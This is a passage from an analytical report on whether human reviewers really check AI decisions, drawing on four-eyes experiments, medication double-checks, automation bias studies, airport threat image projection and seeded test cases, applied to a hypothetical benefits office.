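Other experiments are more favourable to the four-eyes principle. In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) had two people rather than one decide for the firm offering the bribe. This made no difference when the game was played once, but it reduced bribes when the game was repeated. The result is weak evidence about adding a second reviewer, but a deployer could apply it to its vendor by requiring two of the vendor's employees to approve any gift, trip or training offer for reviewers.

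Another laboratory experiment found that the four-eyes principle significantly reduced corruption because it made the outcome of a bribe less certain. The benefit disappeared when an intermediary knew the smallest bribe the official would accept.

A second official may deter bribery as long as outsiders cannot predict what the two will do, which would reconcile these results. Schikora's firms could learn this over ten rounds with the same pair. None of the experiments tested this explanation directly, but it fits the intermediary's effect. In a benefits office, a consultant who represents many employers might know which adjudicators are lenient and play the same role as the intermediary. Choosing the second reviewer at random for each file makes that knowledge less useful, provided nobody outside the office learns the choice before the decision.

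### Double checks of medication

Hospitals have long used second checks, and often require two nurses to confirm the patient, drug and dose before giving a high-risk medicine. The evidence that this works is thin. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two checkers and 2.98 with one. That is 29% fewer errors, but two people had to check about 1,160 medicines to prevent one error. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that such a small difference mattered to patients.

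*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports a 30% lower risk of missed doses where staff had double-checked the prescription. It also cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that two checkers make fewer errors than one. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* cites a review by Koyama and colleagues as showing that double-checking, as nurses carry it out, is not effective. However, insufficient evidence does not prove that double-checking has no effect, and most of the comparisons did not establish whether the second nurse had checked independently.

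When nurses double-check each other's work, the second nurse probably often does not check independently. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* points out that a recorded double check can be anything from an independent check to a colleague confirming what the first nurse has just said. Interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary all make a proper check less likely. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted errors, the typical participant carried out one of the seven steps in the double check. Fewer than half checked the dose, which was the most common step.

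These studies don't show whether a careful second check would prevent many medication errors. They do suggest that when an organisation requires a second signature without giving anyone time for the check, people often sign without checking. A benefits office that adds 2,000 hours of second review to the workload of the same 12 people should expect every refusal to carry two names, though many will have been reviewed only once.

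### Can AI replace the second person?

If a second person is expensive and may not check properly, a deployer might prefer to use another AI system instead. The best evidence on this option comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of a randomised trial with about 106,000 women. In the AI group, the system scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. Most mammograms then went to one radiologist, and those with the highest scores went to two.

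Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. In interim results, using AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. AI can evidently take over much of the second reader's work on this task. Radiologists in the earlier automation bias experiment did badly with a system that was often wrong, so the quality of the system matters a great deal.

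The result does not carry over easily to the review of AI decisions. In Sweden, AI was added to a process in which people had done all the reading. In a benefits office, AI has already recommended the refusal, so replacing the second reviewer with AI would leave one person and two machines. If both systems learned from the same past decisions, they may well make the same mistakes. Many missed cancers are also discovered later, when they cause symptoms, whereas a claimant who was wrongly refused may give up, leaving the mistake undiscovered. The AI Act's rule for remote biometric identification will require two people, so a second AI system would not satisfy it.

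Even a good machine can make the person working with it less attentive. In *Lean back or lean in?*, 42 students looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the other half believed that a robot had already inspected their boards and marked the defects. The robot made no mistakes in the first 240 pictures but missed five defects in the last 80. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, compared with 3.3 for those working after the robot. Both groups took their time and looked at almost all of each board. The second group had therefore apparently looked at the defects without noticing them, a problem that a log of how long each reviewer kept a file open would not have revealed.

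A person working with the robot probably still found more defects than a person alone would have, but the gain was smaller than if people had stayed fully attentive. The robot found 19 of the 24 defects in the last set, and people added 3.3 of the five it missed, for a total of about 22. People working alone would have caught about 20, if they found all kinds of defects as often as they found those five.

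A deployer can avoid this loss of attention by running the second system only after the person has decided. *Artificial intelligence assisted double reading of chest radiographs* describes a system that compared its reading of X-rays with radiologists' finished reports. According to ESR's *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs*, the system read 25,104 X-rays and raised a considerable number of discrepancies, which an outside radiologist had to sort. This radiologist reviewed 5,289 cases and found 47 that seemed to contain an important missed finding, and the hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 of them. The outside radiologist reviewed about 150 cases for each confirmed miss.

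In a benefits office, a second system could search signed refusals for statements the reviewer's notes do not address, such as the warehouse worker's remark that her shifts were unsafe. A person would then look at the flagged files before the refusals went out. This would add a different kind of check without giving the first reviewer a machine's verdict to rely on. A reviewer who knows about the later search may still be slightly less careful.

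### When two reviewers miss more than one

In the previous section's formula, two reviewers who each miss a share *m* of the errors both miss a share *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*). Loafing raises *m*, and deference raises the correlation *r*.

Suppose a reviewer working alone misses 40% of wrongful refusals, but each of two reviewers misses 60% when they share the work. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.24, or 48%, of wrongful refusals. Out of 500, the two reviewers would miss 240 and a single reviewer would miss 200, so the office would pay for a second review and harm 40 more people.

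A rise in the miss rate from 40% to 60% is a severe case of loafing, because each reviewer then catches a third fewer errors. The 25% drop that Cymek measured in 2018 would cut a reviewer's catch rate from 60% to 45%, raising the miss rate to 55%. The table shows how many of the 500 wrongful refusals would get past both reviewers at each level of effort. The last column gives the miss rate at which two reviewers do no better than one who works alone and misses 40%.

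| Correlation *r* | No loafing (each misses 40%) | Loafing as in the 2018 experiments (55%) | Severe loafing (60%) | Break-even miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 151 | 180 | 63% |
| 0.25 | 110 | 182 | 210 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 140 | 213 | 240 | 52% |
| 0.75 | 170 | 244 | 270 | 46% |
| 1 | 200 | 275 | 300 | 40% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the loafing in Cymek's experiments would make two reviewers slightly worse than one. Effort and correlation are separate in these figures, but loafing could also raise the correlation if both reviewers skip the same long or tedious files.

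The table also helps an office decide which problem to tackle first. Of the 213 wrongful refusals, restoring full effort would prevent 73, while halving the correlation through blind review would prevent 31. Doing both would prevent 103. An office that can do neither should keep a single reviewer, who knows that nobody else will catch a mistake, and use the hours saved to telephone claimants.

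## Testing whether reviewers are really reviewing

An office must know how many errors its reviewers miss before it can tell whether loafing or deference has spoiled its reviews. Instead, it usually has the acceptance rate, the share of the system's outputs that reviewers let stand.

### What a 95% acceptance rate can hide

VioGén, the Spanish police system, estimates the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. An officer goes through a form with the woman, including questions such as whether the man has used a weapon. The software turns the answers into a risk level, which helps determine how much protection she gets. The 95% acceptance rate from Eticas' external audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk*, also appears in The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) and in a 2014 study cited by AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain,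 the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020).

The police had made more than 7.1 million assessments by January 2025, according to Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the order that introduced the system's successor, VioGén 2. If officers changed 5% of the scores throughout, they changed about 356,000. The acceptance rate does not measure how many of those changes were improvements.

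Suppose the software gets the risk level wrong in 500 of 10,000 cases. The table shows three officers who each accept 95% of the scores.

| Officer | Scores accepted | Wrong scores changed, out of 500 | Correct scores changed, out of 9,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every error | 9,500 | 500 | 0 |
| Finds half the errors | 9,500 | 250 | 250 |
| Changes 5% of scores at random | 9,500 | 25 | 475 |

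The third officer leaves 950 women with the wrong risk level, almost twice as many as if nobody had checked.

A reviewer's acceptance rate limits the share of errors they can correct. Someone who overrides 5% of outputs when 20% are wrong can correct at most a quarter of the errors. To calculate this limit, the office needs a separate estimate of how often the system is wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends comparing the override rate with the error rate, and concludes that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. That conclusion holds only over enough cases. If 1% of outputs are wrong, a careful reviewer has about a 60% chance of seeing no errors in 50 files.

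A high override rate is also weak evidence that reviewers are really reviewing. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) cites a pooled estimate that clinicians override about 90% of alerts from decision-support software, with individual studies ranging from 49% to 96%. Many of these alerts interrupt the clinician's work, and people can dismiss them out of habit, just as they can accept recommendations that way.

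Reviewers' confidence is also a poor guide to how well they are reviewing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote software. They were confident but missed defects that produced no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault.

The Spanish police also cannot identify careless officers by waiting for a woman to be killed. The psychologist in charge of VioGén told AlgorithmWatch that about one in 10,000 women who report an attacker is later killed, and at that rate most officers who never check the score will never see such a case.

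### Planting errors with known answers

Airports test screeners more directly through threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who notices it presses a button and learns at once that it was a test, then examines the bag again without the fake item. The idea is older than airport screening. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales quote a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about similar proposals for radar operators and industrial inspectors.

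*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of whether these tests work. It covers about 1.2 million test images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and nearly 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to carry real forbidden items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of those items. A screener whose score on the test images was one standard deviation above average had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. The test images therefore measure a real ability, but screeners caught more of them than of the real items, so the scores overstate how well screeners would do against a smuggler.

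The equivalent in AI review is a seeded case, a file with a known error that the office places among real files. The EDPS checklist recommends regular "anomaly injections" of this kind, with a record of each operator's accuracy and speed. The Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests recurring "mystery shopping", in which the deployer introduces misleading data or outputs to check whether the reviewer objects. The ICO also lists mystery shopping, but only as an option to consider.

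The benefits office from the earlier examples could run such a test in six steps:

1. Collect closed files in which an appeal judge or an audit found that the system was wrong, along with some in which it was right. Change the names and other identifying details.
2. Ask two experienced colleagues to decide each file without seeing the recommendation. Drop any file on which they disagree.
3. Make sure the errors run in both directions, so that some files contain a wrongful refusal and others a wrongful grant.
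4. Add the files to the normal queue at random times. If a reviewer may phone the claimant, have a tester ready to answer.
5. Set the case system to stop each decision before it produces a letter or a payment.
6. Record the signed decision, the reason and the time spent, and tell the reviewer the result afterwards.

Correct files matter as much as wrong ones in these tests, because a reviewer who objects to everything will catch every planted error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore calls for measuring both whether reviewers catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone. Airports often can't measure both. When software adds a fake gun to the image of a passenger's bag, it tests only whether the screener finds the gun. Some systems for checked baggage instead show a complete prepared image, so the airport can also show images of harmless bags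 and count false alarms. A benefits office should likewise plant whole files and never alter the recommendation in a real claimant's file.

### What planted errors have shown about people checking AI

Biro and colleagues (2025) used this design with doctors who answer patients' messages. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how 20 primary care doctors received 18 messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the drafts contained errors. According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that all but one doctor "sent" at least one reply with an error in it. The exercise was a simulation, but the participants were practising doctors reading the sort of message they answer every week.

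*EduPanel* (2026) tested experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the correct ratings. The study separately counted how often they changed their own ratings, which was in only 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. Keeping one's own rating can be the right response to a bad one from the AI, so the low rate of change was not necessarily a failure. In a benefits office, however, noting a doubt does not help the claimant if the reviewer then signs the refusal, so the office should score the signed decision rather than the comment.

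An acceptance rate would not have shown either result. But four errors per doctor are far too few to tell which doctors are careful.

### How many seeded cases are enough

Suppose a reviewer catches 12 of 20 seeded errors, or 60%. Luck plays a large part in a result like this, and a confidence interval shows how large. With *n* seeded errors, of which the reviewer catches a share *p*, one standard formula (the Wilson interval) gives the limits as

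(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Intervals calculated in this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

| Seeded errors caught | Share caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 69% |
| 144 of 240 | 60% | 54% to 66% |

After 20 errors, the office can't tell whether this reviewer misses a fifth of wrongful refusals or three fifths. After 100, it knows that the reviewer probably catches at least half. The last row pools 20 errors from each of the office's 12 reviewers. Pooling gives the office a fairly precise overall figure long before it has one for any individual, although the true interval is somewhat wider if reviewers differ a lot or see the same files.

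Ranking people requires more data. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences in performance rather than chance. They cite a minimum of 0.7 for a first indication, and at least 0.8, ideally above 0.9, if the score has consequences for the person. At their airport, reaching 0.7 took an average of 125 test images per screener, reaching 0.8 took 214, and reaching 0.9 took 481. Reliability depends on how much people differ, so these numbers may not hold for adjudicators, but they are still a good reason not to discipline anyone or pay a bonus based on 20 files.

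The main obstacle to copying the airports is low volume. The average screener saw 345 test images in half a year, at a rate of about 3% of bags, which implies some 12,000 bags. A reviewer in the benefits office takes part in 50 disputed refusals a month. If 3% of those files had seeded errors, the reviewer would need more than five years to see 100 errors. At 10%, it would take 20 months, and at 12 minutes a file, the errors would take each reviewer an hour a month, plus the time for the correct files. But people look harder when they expect more errors. That may be good for claimants, but the score would no longer show how the reviewer would perform without the test.

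### Rechecking real decisions

Seeded cases have known answers but are artificial, while blind re-review uses real files. Soon after a decision, a colleague who has seen neither the recommendation nor the outcome decides the same file again from the evidence. Engineers did much the same in Gujarat when they repeated the auditors' pollution readings. If the two decisions differ, a third person can phone both sides to find out who was right.

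An audit of human reviewers has to sample cases where they accepted the AI's decision, because errors they missed don't appear in a log of overrides. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends checking a sample of cases where the reviewer agreed with the AI for rubber-stamping. The EDPS checklist gives the example of sampling 10% of decision logs, including both positive and negative outcomes.

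In the earlier example, reviewers let through 940 refusals a month, 40 of them wrong. A 10% sample has 94 files and will contain about four of the errors. Finding four gives an interval of about 2% to 10% for the error rate, so the office would know only that between 16 and 98 wrongful refusals had probably got through that month. After a year at the same rate, it would have found 48 errors in 1,128 files, and the interval would narrow to between 3% and 6%. These estimates may still be too low, since the colleague who rechecks a file can miss the same error.

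Comparing reviewers requires almost no resources, but it is fair only if they have similar cases. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026) found that the average share of AI-written words that doctors changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another. Some of that gap may reflect how carefully they reviewed the notes, but the specialties also differed, with a median of 8.3% in family practice and 34.4% in ear, nose and throat medicine.

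Random assignment removes this problem. In the rotation schedule described earlier, software draws the second reviewer at random, so the office should compare reviewers on their second reviews. Each of the 12 reviewers does about 25 of these a month. Suppose all of them are equally careful and would override 12%. Each then has a 4% chance of overriding nothing in a given month, and the chance that at least one of the 12 does so is about 40%. A manager who reprimanded every reviewer with no overrides in a month would therefore often be punishing people for chance results. Over a year, each reviewer should override about 36 of 300, and chance alone will rarely take the number below 25 or above 47. A reviewer who overrides only six needs a closer look. That reviewer could still be the only one who is right, so the office needs seeded cases to find out.

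An office can also test reviewers by giving them all the same files. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (2025), six doctors worked from the same 50 AI drafts. One draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five doctors removed the false entry, and the least experienced one left it in. A single error is weak evidence about the effect of experience, but because all six doctors saw the same draft, differences between their cases cannot explain why one missed it.

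A very short review time can prove that a review was perfunctory, but a long one doesn't prove that it was careful, because the file may just have been left open. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports of officers in an armed conflict who approved an AI system's targets in as little as 20 seconds, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic. No one can examine the basis for a target in that time. The office should first find out how long a competent colleague needs for each type of file. It can then look for decisions made well below that time, signatures in quick succession, and reviewers who spend five minutes on a file whether it has two pages or 40.

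### Telling perfunctory review from capture

The office plants both wrongful refusals and wrongful grants so that it can tell perfunctory reviewers from captured ones. A perfunctory reviewer misses both kinds of error, while a captured reviewer may be good at finding errors that cost the deployer money but bad at finding those that save it money. The table shows invented but typical results for four reviewers, each given 50 planted wrongful refusals, 50 planted wrongful grants and 100 correct files.

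| Reviewer | Wrongful refusals caught | Wrongful grants caught | Correct files changed | Time per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 40 | 40 | 5 | Longer for harder files |
| Perfunctory | 5 | 5 | 1 | Short, whatever the file |
| Captured by an employer that gains from refusals | 5 | 40 | 12, nearly all from grant to refusal | Often normal |
| Overriding 10% at random | 5 | 5 | 10 | Short |

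Chance cannot plausibly explain the difference in the third row. The 95% interval is 4% to 21% for the wrongful refusals and 67% to 89% for the wrongful grants, so the reviewer clearly knows how to find an error.

Real overrides can show the same imbalance. The Dutch authority suggests counting how often reviewers change a "yes" to a "no" and the reverse, as a starting point for further investigation. The office has to compare these counts with the system's actual errors. If blind re-review finds 60 wrongful refusals and 20 wrongful grants, an honest reviewer should reverse about three refusals for every grant. A reviewer who mostly reverses grants needs to explain why. The rules can also produce a one-sided pattern. AlgorithmWatch says Spanish officers can increase a VioGén score by hand. If they can't lower one, every override will favour more protection, whatever the officers' motives.

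Reviewers who accept recommendations out of fear are easy to mistake for perfunctory ones. Polish advisers who worried about inspections, for example, had a reason to accept every category the algorithm gave, whichever way it was wrong. To tell the two apart, the office can give the same reviewers a set of files outside the queue, show them the recommendations and promise that no manager will see individual results. Reviewers who find the errors there but miss similar ones in the queue have the necessary skill. The office can then cut their caseload for a few weeks. If they begin to catch errors, they were short of time. If they don't, the office should look at their targets and at what their manager has told them. Neither step is conclusive, since people may try harder in a test.

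Capture can also happen after the review. An adjudicator may honestly override a refusal, and the head of the unit may then reinstate it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends checking afterwards whether reviewers were able to alter outcomes. The benefits office can check this by tracing a sample of overrides to the letters claimants receive.

### When reviewers learn to recognise the tests

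A planted error is useful only if it looks real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 test images from their own airport, in which software had added a threat to an X-ray. They judged that 34% had a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun lying in plain view on a small purse. The share was 65% for threats added to loose belongings in a tray and 8% for those added to a bag. Screeners who notice such flaws can start to look for them instead of weapons.

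Familiarity with the test images has a similar effect. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, scores rose over the four years, and the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 grew from 93 to 189. Screeners may have improved or may have come to know the images, and the data don't show which. Once nearly everyone scores above 90%, the test no longer distinguishes good screeners from very good ones. The researchers advise replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

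In a benefits office, reviewers might recognise a fake test file because the claimant has no earlier correspondence, nobody has heard of the employer or the telephone number doesn't work. Before using a batch of fakes, the office could mix them with real files and ask staff from another office to pick them out. If the staff do better than chance, the fakes need more work. Reviewers talk to each other, so two people at neighbouring desks should not receive the same fake in the same week.

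Buser and colleagues warn of a risk in immediate feedback: screeners who see threats only as test images may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that no test is present. They want airports to keep running covert tests as well. In AI review, mystery shopping can serve as the covert test if a tester files a complete claim under an invented name and the case passes through every stage without the case system marking it as a test. A few people outside the unit must know about the test and be able to stop the payment or refusal.

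### When the measure becomes a target

A manager who hears that a 95% acceptance rate looks suspicious may tell reviewers to override at least 10% of recommendations. If 500 of 10,000 recommendations are wrong, even a perfect reviewer can meet that quota only by changing 500 correct ones. A reviewer who picks files at random will change 950 correct recommendations and 50 wrong ones. Others will log changes that affect nothing, such as a corrected date, as overrides. The office should have no target for overrides. It should count a change as an override only if it changes the outcome for the claimant, and it should include a sample of overrides in the blind re-review.

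Scores on seeded cases are harder to inflate, but some airports reward or penalise screeners for them, so staff have a reason to share what they know about the tests. The Dutch authority also warns that monitoring can have a chilling effect, in which reviewers who feel watched become less willing to question the algorithm openly. An office can reduce this risk by announcing that it plants test files, explaining how it scores them, and using the first results only to train reviewers and adjust workloads.

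### When a test harms someone

In January 2010, Slovak border police hid plastic explosives in the luggage of a man flying to Dublin, to test their sniffer dogs. According to The Irish Times' *Slovakian comedy of errors*, a dog found them, but its handler removed only one of the two batches before he was called away to another task. He forgot the second, and it reached Ireland in the man's luggage. The police had planted the test material on a real passenger and relied on one busy handler to remember to remove it.

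A purely digital test can also disrupt real operations. In 2006 a screener in Atlanta saw what looked like a bomb on her X-ray machine and correctly pressed the button that should have identified it as a test, but the software did not respond. AviationPros' *Glitch Caused Atlanta Airport Shutdown* reports that officials closed the security checkpoints for two hours and delayed all arrivals by at least 90 minutes.

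The EDPS would allow planted anomalies only where they do not affect individuals or harm operators' performance. Using invented claimants meets most of this condition, because a refusal sent by mistake then reaches nobody. The office also needs a block in the case system that stops decisions on planted files from going out, whatever the reviewer does, and a list of those files that someone outside the unit checks off every evening. If a reviewer raises the alarm about a planted file, for instance by reporting suspected fraud to the police, the person who checks the list must be able to confirm at once that it is a test.

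### When the testers answer to the people they test

On 28 April 2006, an official at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs security at most American airports, emailed staff a "Notice of Possible Security Test". The email warned them of secret tests at Jacksonville's airport and described the testers' methods and appearance, according to Nextgov's *Report concludes internal e-mail compromised airport security test* (2009). The tests covered 12 airports. The Inspector General of the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, found that TSA officials had compromised the tests and made no effort to report it. The inquiry began in November 2007, a year and a half after the email, according to DHS OIG's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009).

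Checkpoint managers at San Francisco's airport, where a private company did the screening, also received warnings when undercover inspectors arrived. AviationPros' *Airport Screeners Alerted to Inspectors* reports that the Inspector General confirmed this after a former employee of the company complained.

A benefits manager with a savings target would have similar reasons to interfere, and easier ways to do it. The manager could choose only obvious errors for the library, tell reviewers which week to be careful, or leave the worst reviewer's results out of the report. The ICO expects organisations to report their test results to senior management, but this does not help if senior management set the savings target. The testers should therefore work for internal audit or the head of appeals, who would choose the files and keep the dates secret from the unit. They would send the full results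 to the manager and an outside body, such as the regulator, at the same time.
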